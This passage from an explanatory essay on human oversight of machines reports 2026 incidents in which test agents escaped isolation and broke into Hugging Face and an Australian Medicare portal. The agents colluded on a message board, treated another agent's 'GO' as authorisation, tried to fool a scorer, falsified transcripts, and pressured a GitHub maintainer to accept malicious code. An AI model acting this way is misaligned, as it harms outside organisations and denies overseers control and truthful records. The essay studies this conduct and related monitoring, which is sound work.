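Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs easier to see. They can reduce this bias by reconstructing what was on the screen at each moment, as the NTSB did in Tempe, but they can't always do so. The Defense Science Board had classified records and months of briefings, but still concluded that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot accidents.

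## Incident reports of AI systems acting without permission

Horizon's false shortfalls ruined branch managers only because investigators, lawyers and courts accepted them. An AI agent may do damage before anybody has accepted its work or even seen it. Wiener had to illustrate this danger with a hypothetical bottle factory and a story about a magic monkey's paw. In 2026, OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute published accounts of real agents that attacked organisations nobody had told them to attack. The accounts also record when people noticed and what they did next, so we can ask how much of the trouble came from the agents and how much from their overseers.

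### How agents under test broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into software, partly to decide what safeguards they need before release. It runs these tests with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be sealed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how agents in one such test got onto the internet in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained login credentials and some private data. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, was responsible for most of the attack.

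OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from those 198.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had the answers but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. The scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

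The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task. Most took part anyway, though some refused. One agent held off running code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and ran the code. This looks much like human over-deference, except that both parties were machines.

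### Chances to stop the attack

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the breach. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July incident still did not know what the message board meant |
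| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents that were misusing an internal service to exchange messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of that service and overloaded it | Took it offline, closed the weaknesses they had found, and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
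| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests and traced the breach to OpenAI's agents |

The decision on 27 June fits the definition of over-deference quite well. The staff had looked into the alert and knew that the agents were doing something they shouldn't, but let them continue. OpenAI doesn't say why. In a test of hacking ability, an agent that hacks the wrong thing may look much like one that is doing well. The significance of the alert is also easier to see now than it was then.

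Stopping that run might only have delayed the attack. Staff intervened on 5 July, but they resumed testing two days later without understanding why the agents had been communicating, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to do it. Preventing the breach probably required someone to work out what the agents were trying to achieve and keep testing suspended until they had dealt with it. Some employees knew about the message board, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand its significance. The Post Office had a similar problem because the people who knew most about Horizon's errors had no power to act on them.

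Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. OpenAI identified its agents as the source on 20 July, when it found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. The agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers nine days earlier, and the attack had been over for a week. Wijk and colleagues say the attack declined because many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July and because the agents found little that helped them fool the scorer. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening, so nobody there overruled the agents.

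The agents also moved quickly, going from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. A person who checked on them once every 24 hours, at a time unrelated to the attack, would have had about a 54% chance of looking during those hours, and would then have had to recognise what they saw. This fits Wiener's warning that people may understand what a fast machine is doing only after it has finished.

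OpenAI has software monitors that can continuously read agents' written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may overstate how well monitoring would have worked, since OpenAI has used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An alert also does little good if people decide not to act on it, as happened in June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Staff therefore need less evidence to override the agents, which will probably interrupt more harmless work too.

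People who investigate an agent need an accurate record of what it did. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agent transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, all on a small scale. The agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but a false record could also mislead a human reader.

### The Medicare portal

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed an earlier breach while it was happening. On 18 June in the United States (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data, some of it non-public.

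| Event | Date (Australian time) | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review old runs. For about the first 54 days, it lacked the information to act. For the next 29 days, its staff knew what the agent had done, but the agency could not repair the weakness because it did not know about the breach. OpenAI then sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The agent's activity had ended in June, and everything that went wrong after 12 August happened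 because people failed to pass on information.

The direct harm seems to have been small. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor and said there was no sign that the agent had obtained citizens' personal data. However, OpenAI's first account was not entirely reliable. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI first said by email that it had found no evidence of the agent accessing credentials, but later said that credentials had been retrieved and that four Australian government sites were involved.

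OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

There is some evidence that OpenAI now responds faster when its models act without permission. New monitoring raises an alarm when a model in training uses the internet without permission, and OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. If so, much of the earlier delay was avoidable, and people could reduce such delays without making the agents less capable. Anthropic said at a hearing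 that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites by its own models.

### A maintainer who refused

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident while testing several companies' models on hacking challenges. It counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Some were directed at real people and organisations. Its technical paper, which Willison quotes, dates the activity to 25 to 28 July and reports that the attempts failed and did no known harm.

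On 28 July, staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems and contained the incident within about an hour. It had been going on for up to three days, but they found it far sooner than OpenAI found either of its breaches. Nothing suggests that they hesitated to overrule the agents once they knew.

In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. It is unclear how far the model recognised that the maintainer was a real person.

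None of the five obstacles seems to have stopped this maintainer, whose ordinary work includes judging code from strangers. The default also helped, because new code stays out of a project until a maintainer accepts it. A maintainer who is busy or unsure can keep the project safe by doing nothing, whereas an agent already running a task usually continues until someone stops it.

One refusal doesn't show how often people would refuse, especially since AI systems out-argued elite debaters in the persuasion experiment. An agent can also approach many people. If each of 20 maintainers independently had a 95% chance of refusing, the agent would still have about a 64% chance of persuading at least one. Human judgement may therefore be a poor defence across the thousands of projects that other software depends on, even if it works well for any single project.

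### Decisions to pause and withhold models

Stopping the training of its next product can be much more expensive for a developer than stopping a misbehaving agent. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI reports that the work on safeguards caused significant costs and delays. The pause lasted two weeks, and the large run went ahead on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

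A second pause followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, announced a pause in other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

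OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

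These decisions count against the idea that people have become unwilling to overrule machines. Each company gave up time in a race with its competitors because of what its models had done or might do. But the companies had strong reasons to act besides caution. OpenAI's first pause came after a breach that had already publicly embarrassed it, and customers would have little use for a model that exceeds its instructions. The companies also controlled the computers the models ran on, so they could stop training whenever they chose. They would have much less control over a model that had copied itself elsewhere, or one that anybody could download.

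It is hard to tell whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, because nobody can learn what the model would have done if released, just as nobody can learn what jailed defendants would have done if judges had let them go. The short pauses and the shelved release differ from the slowdown Amodei proposed in September because they responded to particular faults and did not limit how fast capabilities could grow once those faults were fixed.

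### Counting incidents that developers choose to report

Most of the agents in these incidents were being tested or trained, often without the safeguards that customers' models have. When OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the instructions and software of ordinary ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. The 8% of runs in AISI's challenges is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents misbehave in everyday use.

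Rare faults can still matter when there are enough runs. Information Age reports that OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A fault that occurs once in a million runs would cause about 1,000 incidents per billion. Results from a flawed test can also be relevant. OpenAI accidentally gave some agents impossible tasks, but customers will do that too, and a safe agent would report the problem and stop.

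Outside investigators could check only part of OpenAI's account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment and say that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important from their report. But they were not assigned to examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI conducted its own investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The evidence about the agents is therefore partly independent, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew and did comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

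METR has since called for independent investigations into what caused such incidents and whether a developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so the public might need a narrower one first.

In September, OpenAI published six more incidents and a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). A company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them will appear more dangerous than one that does neither, so we can't rank developers by how many they report. Like accident investigations, the published cases also tend to leave out times when somebody stopped an agent within a minute and times when nobody noticed what it did.

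Governments can require developers to report the incidents they find. On 10 November, Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that immediate reporting of such incidents will become mandatory, but UA.News describes a recommendation only to consider this. A reporting duty would have addressed the 29 days when OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach and the agency didn't, but not the 54 days before OpenAI noticed it.

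## Trials of ways to make people check the machine

A duty to report incidents gets information to people who lacked it. It would not have helped the OpenAI staff who looked into an alert in June and let the agents continue, or the paid testers who approved dangerous commands shown on their screens. Researchers have tried to change how such people behave by warning them, training them, holding them responsible, slowing them down and giving them more to read. A trial must measure both the catch rate (*d*) and the false override rate (*f*) to show that people end up better off, but many measure only the catch rate.

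### Warnings and training

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments. Participants played doctors who classified pictures of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light, and an AI recommendation appeared above each picture. The AI classified 50 of the 60 pictures correctly and the other ten, which had a 60–40 split of colours, incorrectly. The right answer was easy to see, since people who did the third experiment without the AI misclassified those ten only 4% of the time.

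Some of the 175 students in the first experiment read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The later experiments were done with people recruited online and used a more general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes.

| Mistakes on the pictures the AI got wrong | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
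| Experiment 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| Experiment 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 29% |
| Experiment 2, general warning | 17% | 30% |
| Experiment 3, same general warning | 32% | 35% |

The third experiment nearly repeated the second, but the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Across the two experiments combined, the general warning cut mistakes from about 32% to 24%. Vicente and Matute recommend stating a system's error rate instead of its accuracy, but the difference between the groups given those two figures in the first experiment could easily be due to chance.

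People who were warned made hardly any more mistakes on the pictures the AI got right, so the warning led them to reject almost no good advice. This may not hold for harder tasks, such as reading a blurry scan, where the right answer is less obvious and a suspicious doctor could more easily reject it.

Students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy guessed that it was wrong 22% of the time, closer to the truth (17%) than the guess of either informed group, yet they followed its errors most often. Ignorance of the error rate therefore does not seem to have been the problem. If the warning works, it probably does so by prompting people to pay attention to the picture. The task took about a quarter of an hour, and nobody knows whether the warning would still work on people who had seen it every morning for a year.

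Training can go further than a warning. In the experiment that compared students working alone with students working in pairs, Skitka also varied what the 144 students learned before they flew the simulator. She told some that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

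| Preparation | False instructions obeyed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 |
| Told they must check, and taught about the errors | 2.59 |

Teaching students about the errors raised the share of false instructions they caught from 36% to 57%. Ordering them to check made no significant difference by itself, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message from the aid. None of these measures affected how many events students missed when the aid did not report them, which was about 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in a 2000 journal article.

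Inattention would explain this pattern. A false instruction reminds students to look at the gauge, and trained students know how to respond to that reminder. When the aid gives no instruction, students get no reminder and have to keep scanning the gauges while steering with the joystick. A hospital that trains its nurses about automation bias might reasonably hope that they will question bad alerts more often, but it has little reason to expect them to spot dangerous prescriptions that never triggered an alert.

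Skitka's report doesn't give the number of correct instructions that trained students ignored, so it is unclear how much good advice the training led them to reject. The trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that longer training is not always enough either. Under European law, overseers of high-risk AI are expected to be aware of automation bias, but this evidence suggests that awareness helps with only some of the errors that matter.

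### Holding people responsible

In Skitka's earlier experiment, the students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors, which suggests giving the responsibility back to them. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and both groups showed less automation bias than students who were not accountable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated task in which 52 students had to tell friendly forces from enemies with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

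Making people accountable worked less well on professionals. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran a similar test on pilots of highly computerised aircraft and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back through the data, and being careful may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check more. Perhaps pilots already feel answerable for their aircraft, so an instruction adds nothing, while students in a laboratory start with nothing at stake. Reminders may also be too weak. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, stressing to people using an AI hiring tool that the final decision was their responsibility did not help.

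Accountability can affect people's willingness to check the machine and how much attention they pay, but it can't give them skill, information, time or authority. The Horizon branch managers were already highly accountable, and more accountability would not have given them these things. Accountability can also make people defer more, as with Dennett's doctor and the Kentucky judges, who had less to fear if they followed the machine. Whether it makes people check depends on whether they expect more trouble for following the machine when it is wrong or for overruling it when it is right.

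Employers who want proof that people checked the machine often ask for a written justification. But when pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" signs that they had expected to see but that had not been there. A written justification may therefore be sincere and still describe evidence that the writer never saw.

### Forced pauses

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. Researchers call these techniques cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) extends the idea to the plans an AI proposes when helping someone write. According to the paper, too much disruption can make people perform worse.

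In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI named the ingredient to replace and was right 75% of the time. In the ordinary version, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the versions with a forced pause, people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The analysis covered 199 people.

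| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

(The middle row comes from the other two, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.)

The pause more than tripled the catch rate and cut the share of people who copied the AI's wrong answer from 64% to 48%. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so people who paused must have rejected enough good suggestions to roughly offset the extra errors they corrected. They still caught far fewer errors than people who never saw the AI's answer. The AI alone would have scored 75%, which is higher than people scored using it, with or without a pause.

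The three kinds of pause did not differ significantly. Making people commit to an answer first may be no better than making them wait, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. It matters whether waiting is enough, because having people answer every question on their own first takes away much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

People found the system more complex when it made them pause. Those who enjoy hard thinking disliked the pauses most and trusted the AI less when it used them, but they gained the most when choosing both which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forced pauses could widen the gap between people who like thinking and people who don't. But when the AI was wrong, the two groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove.

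A pause addresses inattention and, when there is time to spare, haste. It would not have helped a Patriot crew that had one minute to decide.

### When catching more errors makes things worse

Buçinca and colleagues' pauses prevented about as many mistakes as they caused because their AI was wrong so often. With a more accurate machine, the same trade-off does harm. Suppose a machine is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases (*e* = 5%), and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors (*d*) and overturns 1% of its right answers (*f*). Her employer then introduces a forced pause that raises *d* by 20 percentage points and *f* by 5, about the same changes as in the meal experiment.

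| | *d* | *f* | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | – | – | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| With reviewer | 40% | 1% | 20 | 9.5 | about 96.1% |
| With reviewer and pause | 60% | 6% | 30 | 57 | 92.3% |

The pause corrects 10 more errors and spoils about 48 more right answers. A check that used to add a percentage point to accuracy now takes away almost three, even though the reviewer catches half as many errors again as before. In general, a remedy raises accuracy only if

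**rise in *f* < rise in *d* × *e* / (1 − *e*)**

If a machine is wrong a quarter of the time, *f* can rise by up to a third as much as *d*. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, *f* can rise by only a nineteenth as much, so a 20-point increase in the catch rate would offset about one extra point of false overrides. Experimenters plant many errors so that they have enough to count, which makes their remedies look better than they would be with a reliable machine.

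The pause in this example is still worth having if a missed error does at least five times as much harm as a false override. It could also be used selectively. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strictest pauses for the few cases where they seem likely to improve the decision, taking into account the AI's uncertainty. If a machine that is wrong 5% of the time could identify a group of cases in which it is wrong 25% of the time, the same pause would do slightly more good than harm within that group. This depends on the machine accurately estimating when it is likely to be wrong, and it leaves errors made with high confidence unchecked.

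Changing the machine is sometimes easier than getting people to check it. BrainFacts describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. An AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but almost half of the remaining mistakes seemed to come from automation bias. The researchers studied how the AI went wrong and adjusted it to make it less likely to mislead the clinicians. This lowers *e* without requiring the clinicians to do more.

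### Explanations and sources

In the meal experiment, everyone who saw the AI's suggestion also saw an explanation, which is meant to supply the information a reviewer lacks. When there was no pause, they still copied the AI's wrong answers about two-thirds of the time. Vicente and Matute cite Vaccaro's review of human–AI experiments, in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together.

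*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason for the mixed results. It argues that people check an AI's answer when they expect the benefit to justify the effort. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. When the task was hard, explanations reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer alone. When the explanation was harder to understand, people used it less and deferred more. A bonus for doing the task properly also made them defer less, as payment and feedback did with Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

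On this view, an explanation helps when checking with it takes less effort than either doing the task or checking without it. A route drawn through a large maze is much quicker to check than the maze is to solve. A page of reasoning about a medical scan may take longer to check than the scan takes to read, and a busy doctor will skip it. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice". That is encouraging, because people can change their choice when the effort involved changes. But it is a weaker explanation for the people in the Berlin experiments who opened every reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis than for people who never look.

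Language models produce explanations that are easy to read but may be hard to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

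A reader who can't judge a machine's answer probably can't judge its fluent explanation either, since both come from the same machine. A source gives her something outside the machine to compare the answer with. But opening the source takes time, and a reader who is reassured just by seeing a link would be worse off than before.

Replacing a machine's verdict with other information may matter as much as adding information to it. In the hiring research that BrainFacts describes, rating candidates on several factors helped, compared with giving a single score from zero to five. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) says that in his own research people came to rely more on assistants that gave direct answers than on ones that supported their deliberation, and later missed even obvious errors. His essay gives no figures and describes an association,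 so it is weaker evidence than the maze studies. It suggests, though, that a short trial could pick the wrong design, because direct answers would look better until the machine made a mistake.

### Planted errors

People get little practice at catching failures when a machine rarely fails, and one response is to add fake failures. Airport security software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real passengers' bags, and afterwards shows screeners a message that the object was not there. This keeps screeners looking, and it lets their employer keep a running estimate of *d*, which it can't get from ordinary records.

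The main support for planting errors comes from research on visual search. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. In later experiments, they found that rarity mainly made people less willing to report a target, rather than less able to see it, and that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped to counteract this. Planted errors should therefore raise the catch rate, but they do so by lowering the amount of evidence people demand, so false alarms should rise too. That trade-off is worthwhile at an airport, where a false alarm means a few minutes spent searching a bag, but not for the reviewer in the earlier example.

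Looking for a knife also differs from supervising a machine that has already given an answer. The closest evidence about supervision is Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, in which testers became less watchful as a session went on. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study couldn't show whether regular planted commands would keep testers alert. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affect people more than its successes do, which is a reason to hope they would.

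If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases and an employer plants one false output in every 100, the reviewer sees about ten fakes for each real error and spends time checking and clearing them. She may also start to assume that anything strange is a test, which is dangerous when the error is real. The fakes also have to be harmless if she misses them, which is easy to arrange for a picture of a bomb but harder for a command that an agent is about to run.

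### Practice without the machine

One proposed remedy for lost skill is regular work with the machine switched off. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that this trains the wrong skill. Their pilots could still largely fly by hand but were much weaker at navigation and fault-finding, which pilots need in order to notice when the automation is wrong.

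In the colonoscopy study, the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they still did nearly half of their examinations without the AI, far more unaided practice than most schedules would provide. If the AI caused the fall, which is uncertain, alternating between working with and without it was not enough to prevent the fall.

In Vicente and Matute's study, the AI's influence also weakened but did not disappear in the few minutes after it was switched off. In the third experiment, people who had received no warning made mistakes on 35% of the pictures the AI got wrong. When they then worked alone, they made mistakes on 24% of similar pictures, compared with 6% for people who had never had the AI. People who had read the warning before using the AI made mistakes on 15%. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning kept people from absorbing the AI's bias, but the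 difference between 15% and 24% was not statistically significant.

Practice on real cases without the machine deprives some people of its benefits. In the invented example from the discussion of lost skill, a doctor in practice misses 30% of polyps alone and 6% with an AI, while a doctor out of practice misses 9% with it. If a doctor does a share *p* of her examinations unaided to stay in practice, she misses 6% + 24% × *p* overall. This is below 9% only when *p* is less than one in eight. If keeping the skill takes more unaided work than that, she serves her patients better by letting it fade, unless the AI is often unavailable.

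Simulators and recorded cases let people make mistakes without hurting anybody, as when a doctor misses a polyp in an old video. They take staff time, but they let people practise the most important skill, disagreeing with a machine that has just given a plausible wrong answer. A fair test would randomly assign doctors or pilots to different amounts of this practice and measure, months later, how many of the machine's errors they caught and how many of its right answers they rejected.

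## Laws and developers' rules on human oversight

Employers and public agencies have mostly been free to decide how to train the people who check a machine and whether to let them overrule it. The European Union's AI Act will limit that freedom for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, credit decisions and policing, or built into medical devices and machinery. Other rules restrict decisions that no person has reviewed. AI developers also publish rules on how their models should treat the people who rely on them.

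### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable these people to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system safely, for example with a stop button, and to "remain aware" of automation bias.

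The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles address most of the obstacles to second-guessing a machine.

| Obstacle | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias | None specific |
| Lack of skill | None specific | Choose competent, trained people |
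| Lack of information | Let overseers understand the system and interpret its output | None specific |
| Lack of time | None specific | None specific |
| Lack of authority | Let overseers reverse the output and stop the system | Choose people with authority |

A caseworker with 30 seconds per file could have every ability listed in Article 14 but too little time to use them. Neither article mentions time, though a court might decide that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at that speed, or that the "support" a deployer owes includes enough time.

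These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to start them on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that some systems public authorities already use will have until August 2030.

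The duties will not apply to some systems at all. Horizon, an ordinary accounting program, would almost certainly not have counted as AI. A provider can also decide that a system in one of the listed fields is not high-risk, for instance because it only supports an assessment that a person has already made. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that people may over-rely on a system even if its makers only meant it to support them. The exemption therefore depends on people resisting the bias described in Article 14.

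Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate. In Edakoth and colleagues' face-matching experiment, volunteers caught 79% of false matches from the strictest security setting. If two volunteers made mistakes independently, both would accept only about 4% of those false matches. But volunteers also rejected, or were unsure about, 33% of the true matches, so requiring two to agree would lose about 55% of them. Trained staff with easier pairs should lose far fewer. A second person would probably catch fewer false matches than this calculation suggests, because the same lookalikes fool many people.

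### Proving that somebody deferred

A provider that breaches Article 14 can face a substantial fine, but Laux and Ruschemeier think the duty to make people aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce. One bad decision rarely proves bias, and re-running a workplace's decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check what the overseers had learned about automation bias or look for suspiciously quick approvals in the system's records.

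Even an expert may not be able to tell whether the machine was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a hiring system's provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system then picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's rule, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. A manager who lets the result stand may have deferred to the machine or sensibly concluded that a difference of one person means little.

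The law is also one-sided because Article 14 names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a provider might comply by designing a system that encourages people to doubt it too much. The deployer and the people it makes decisions about would suffer from the resulting mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate some human error to keep decisions from passing to machines. They would prefer the Act's accompanying technical standards to refer to current research on all the relevant biases. That would be an improvement, since the trials of warnings and training suggest that awareness alone prevents only some errors.

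### Decisions made by a machine alone

The AI Act regulates the conditions in which people oversee a system, while the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, regulates the decision itself. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing of personal data. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's consent.

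According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, regulators don't let an organisation avoid Article 22 by having an employee merely sign each decision. They expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the ruling means that a loan decision can count as automated if the lender bases it decisively on the score, even when an employee has real power to decide otherwise. A company could therefore give its staff all the abilities in Article 14 and still break Article 22 if those staff let the machine decide. But a lender's rate of agreement with the score would not show how much its staff relied on it, for the same reason that Spanish officers' 95% agreement with VioGén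 doesn't show how much they relied on that system.

In 2026, California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would bar employers from firing or disciplining someone solely because of an AI system's output, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). If the employer relied mainly on an automated system to evaluate the worker, a person would have to review and corroborate the decision. Workers would have a right to know that the employer had used AI and could ask to review the data behind the decision.

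The bill still needed the governor's signature when it passed. Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier version the previous October. He shared the concern about unregulated AI decisions, but HR Dive quotes him objecting that that version had "overly broad restrictions" and required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

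The 2026 bill's value depends partly on what "corroborate" means. If a manager must find evidence of misconduct that doesn't come from the AI, the rule would make it much harder to approve a dismissal without checking. If reading the AI's report and agreeing with it is enough, the manager could comply while deferring completely to the AI. The worker's right to see the data would still help, because workers often know facts about their own conduct that the manager and the AI lack.

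### Rules that assume people can oversee machines

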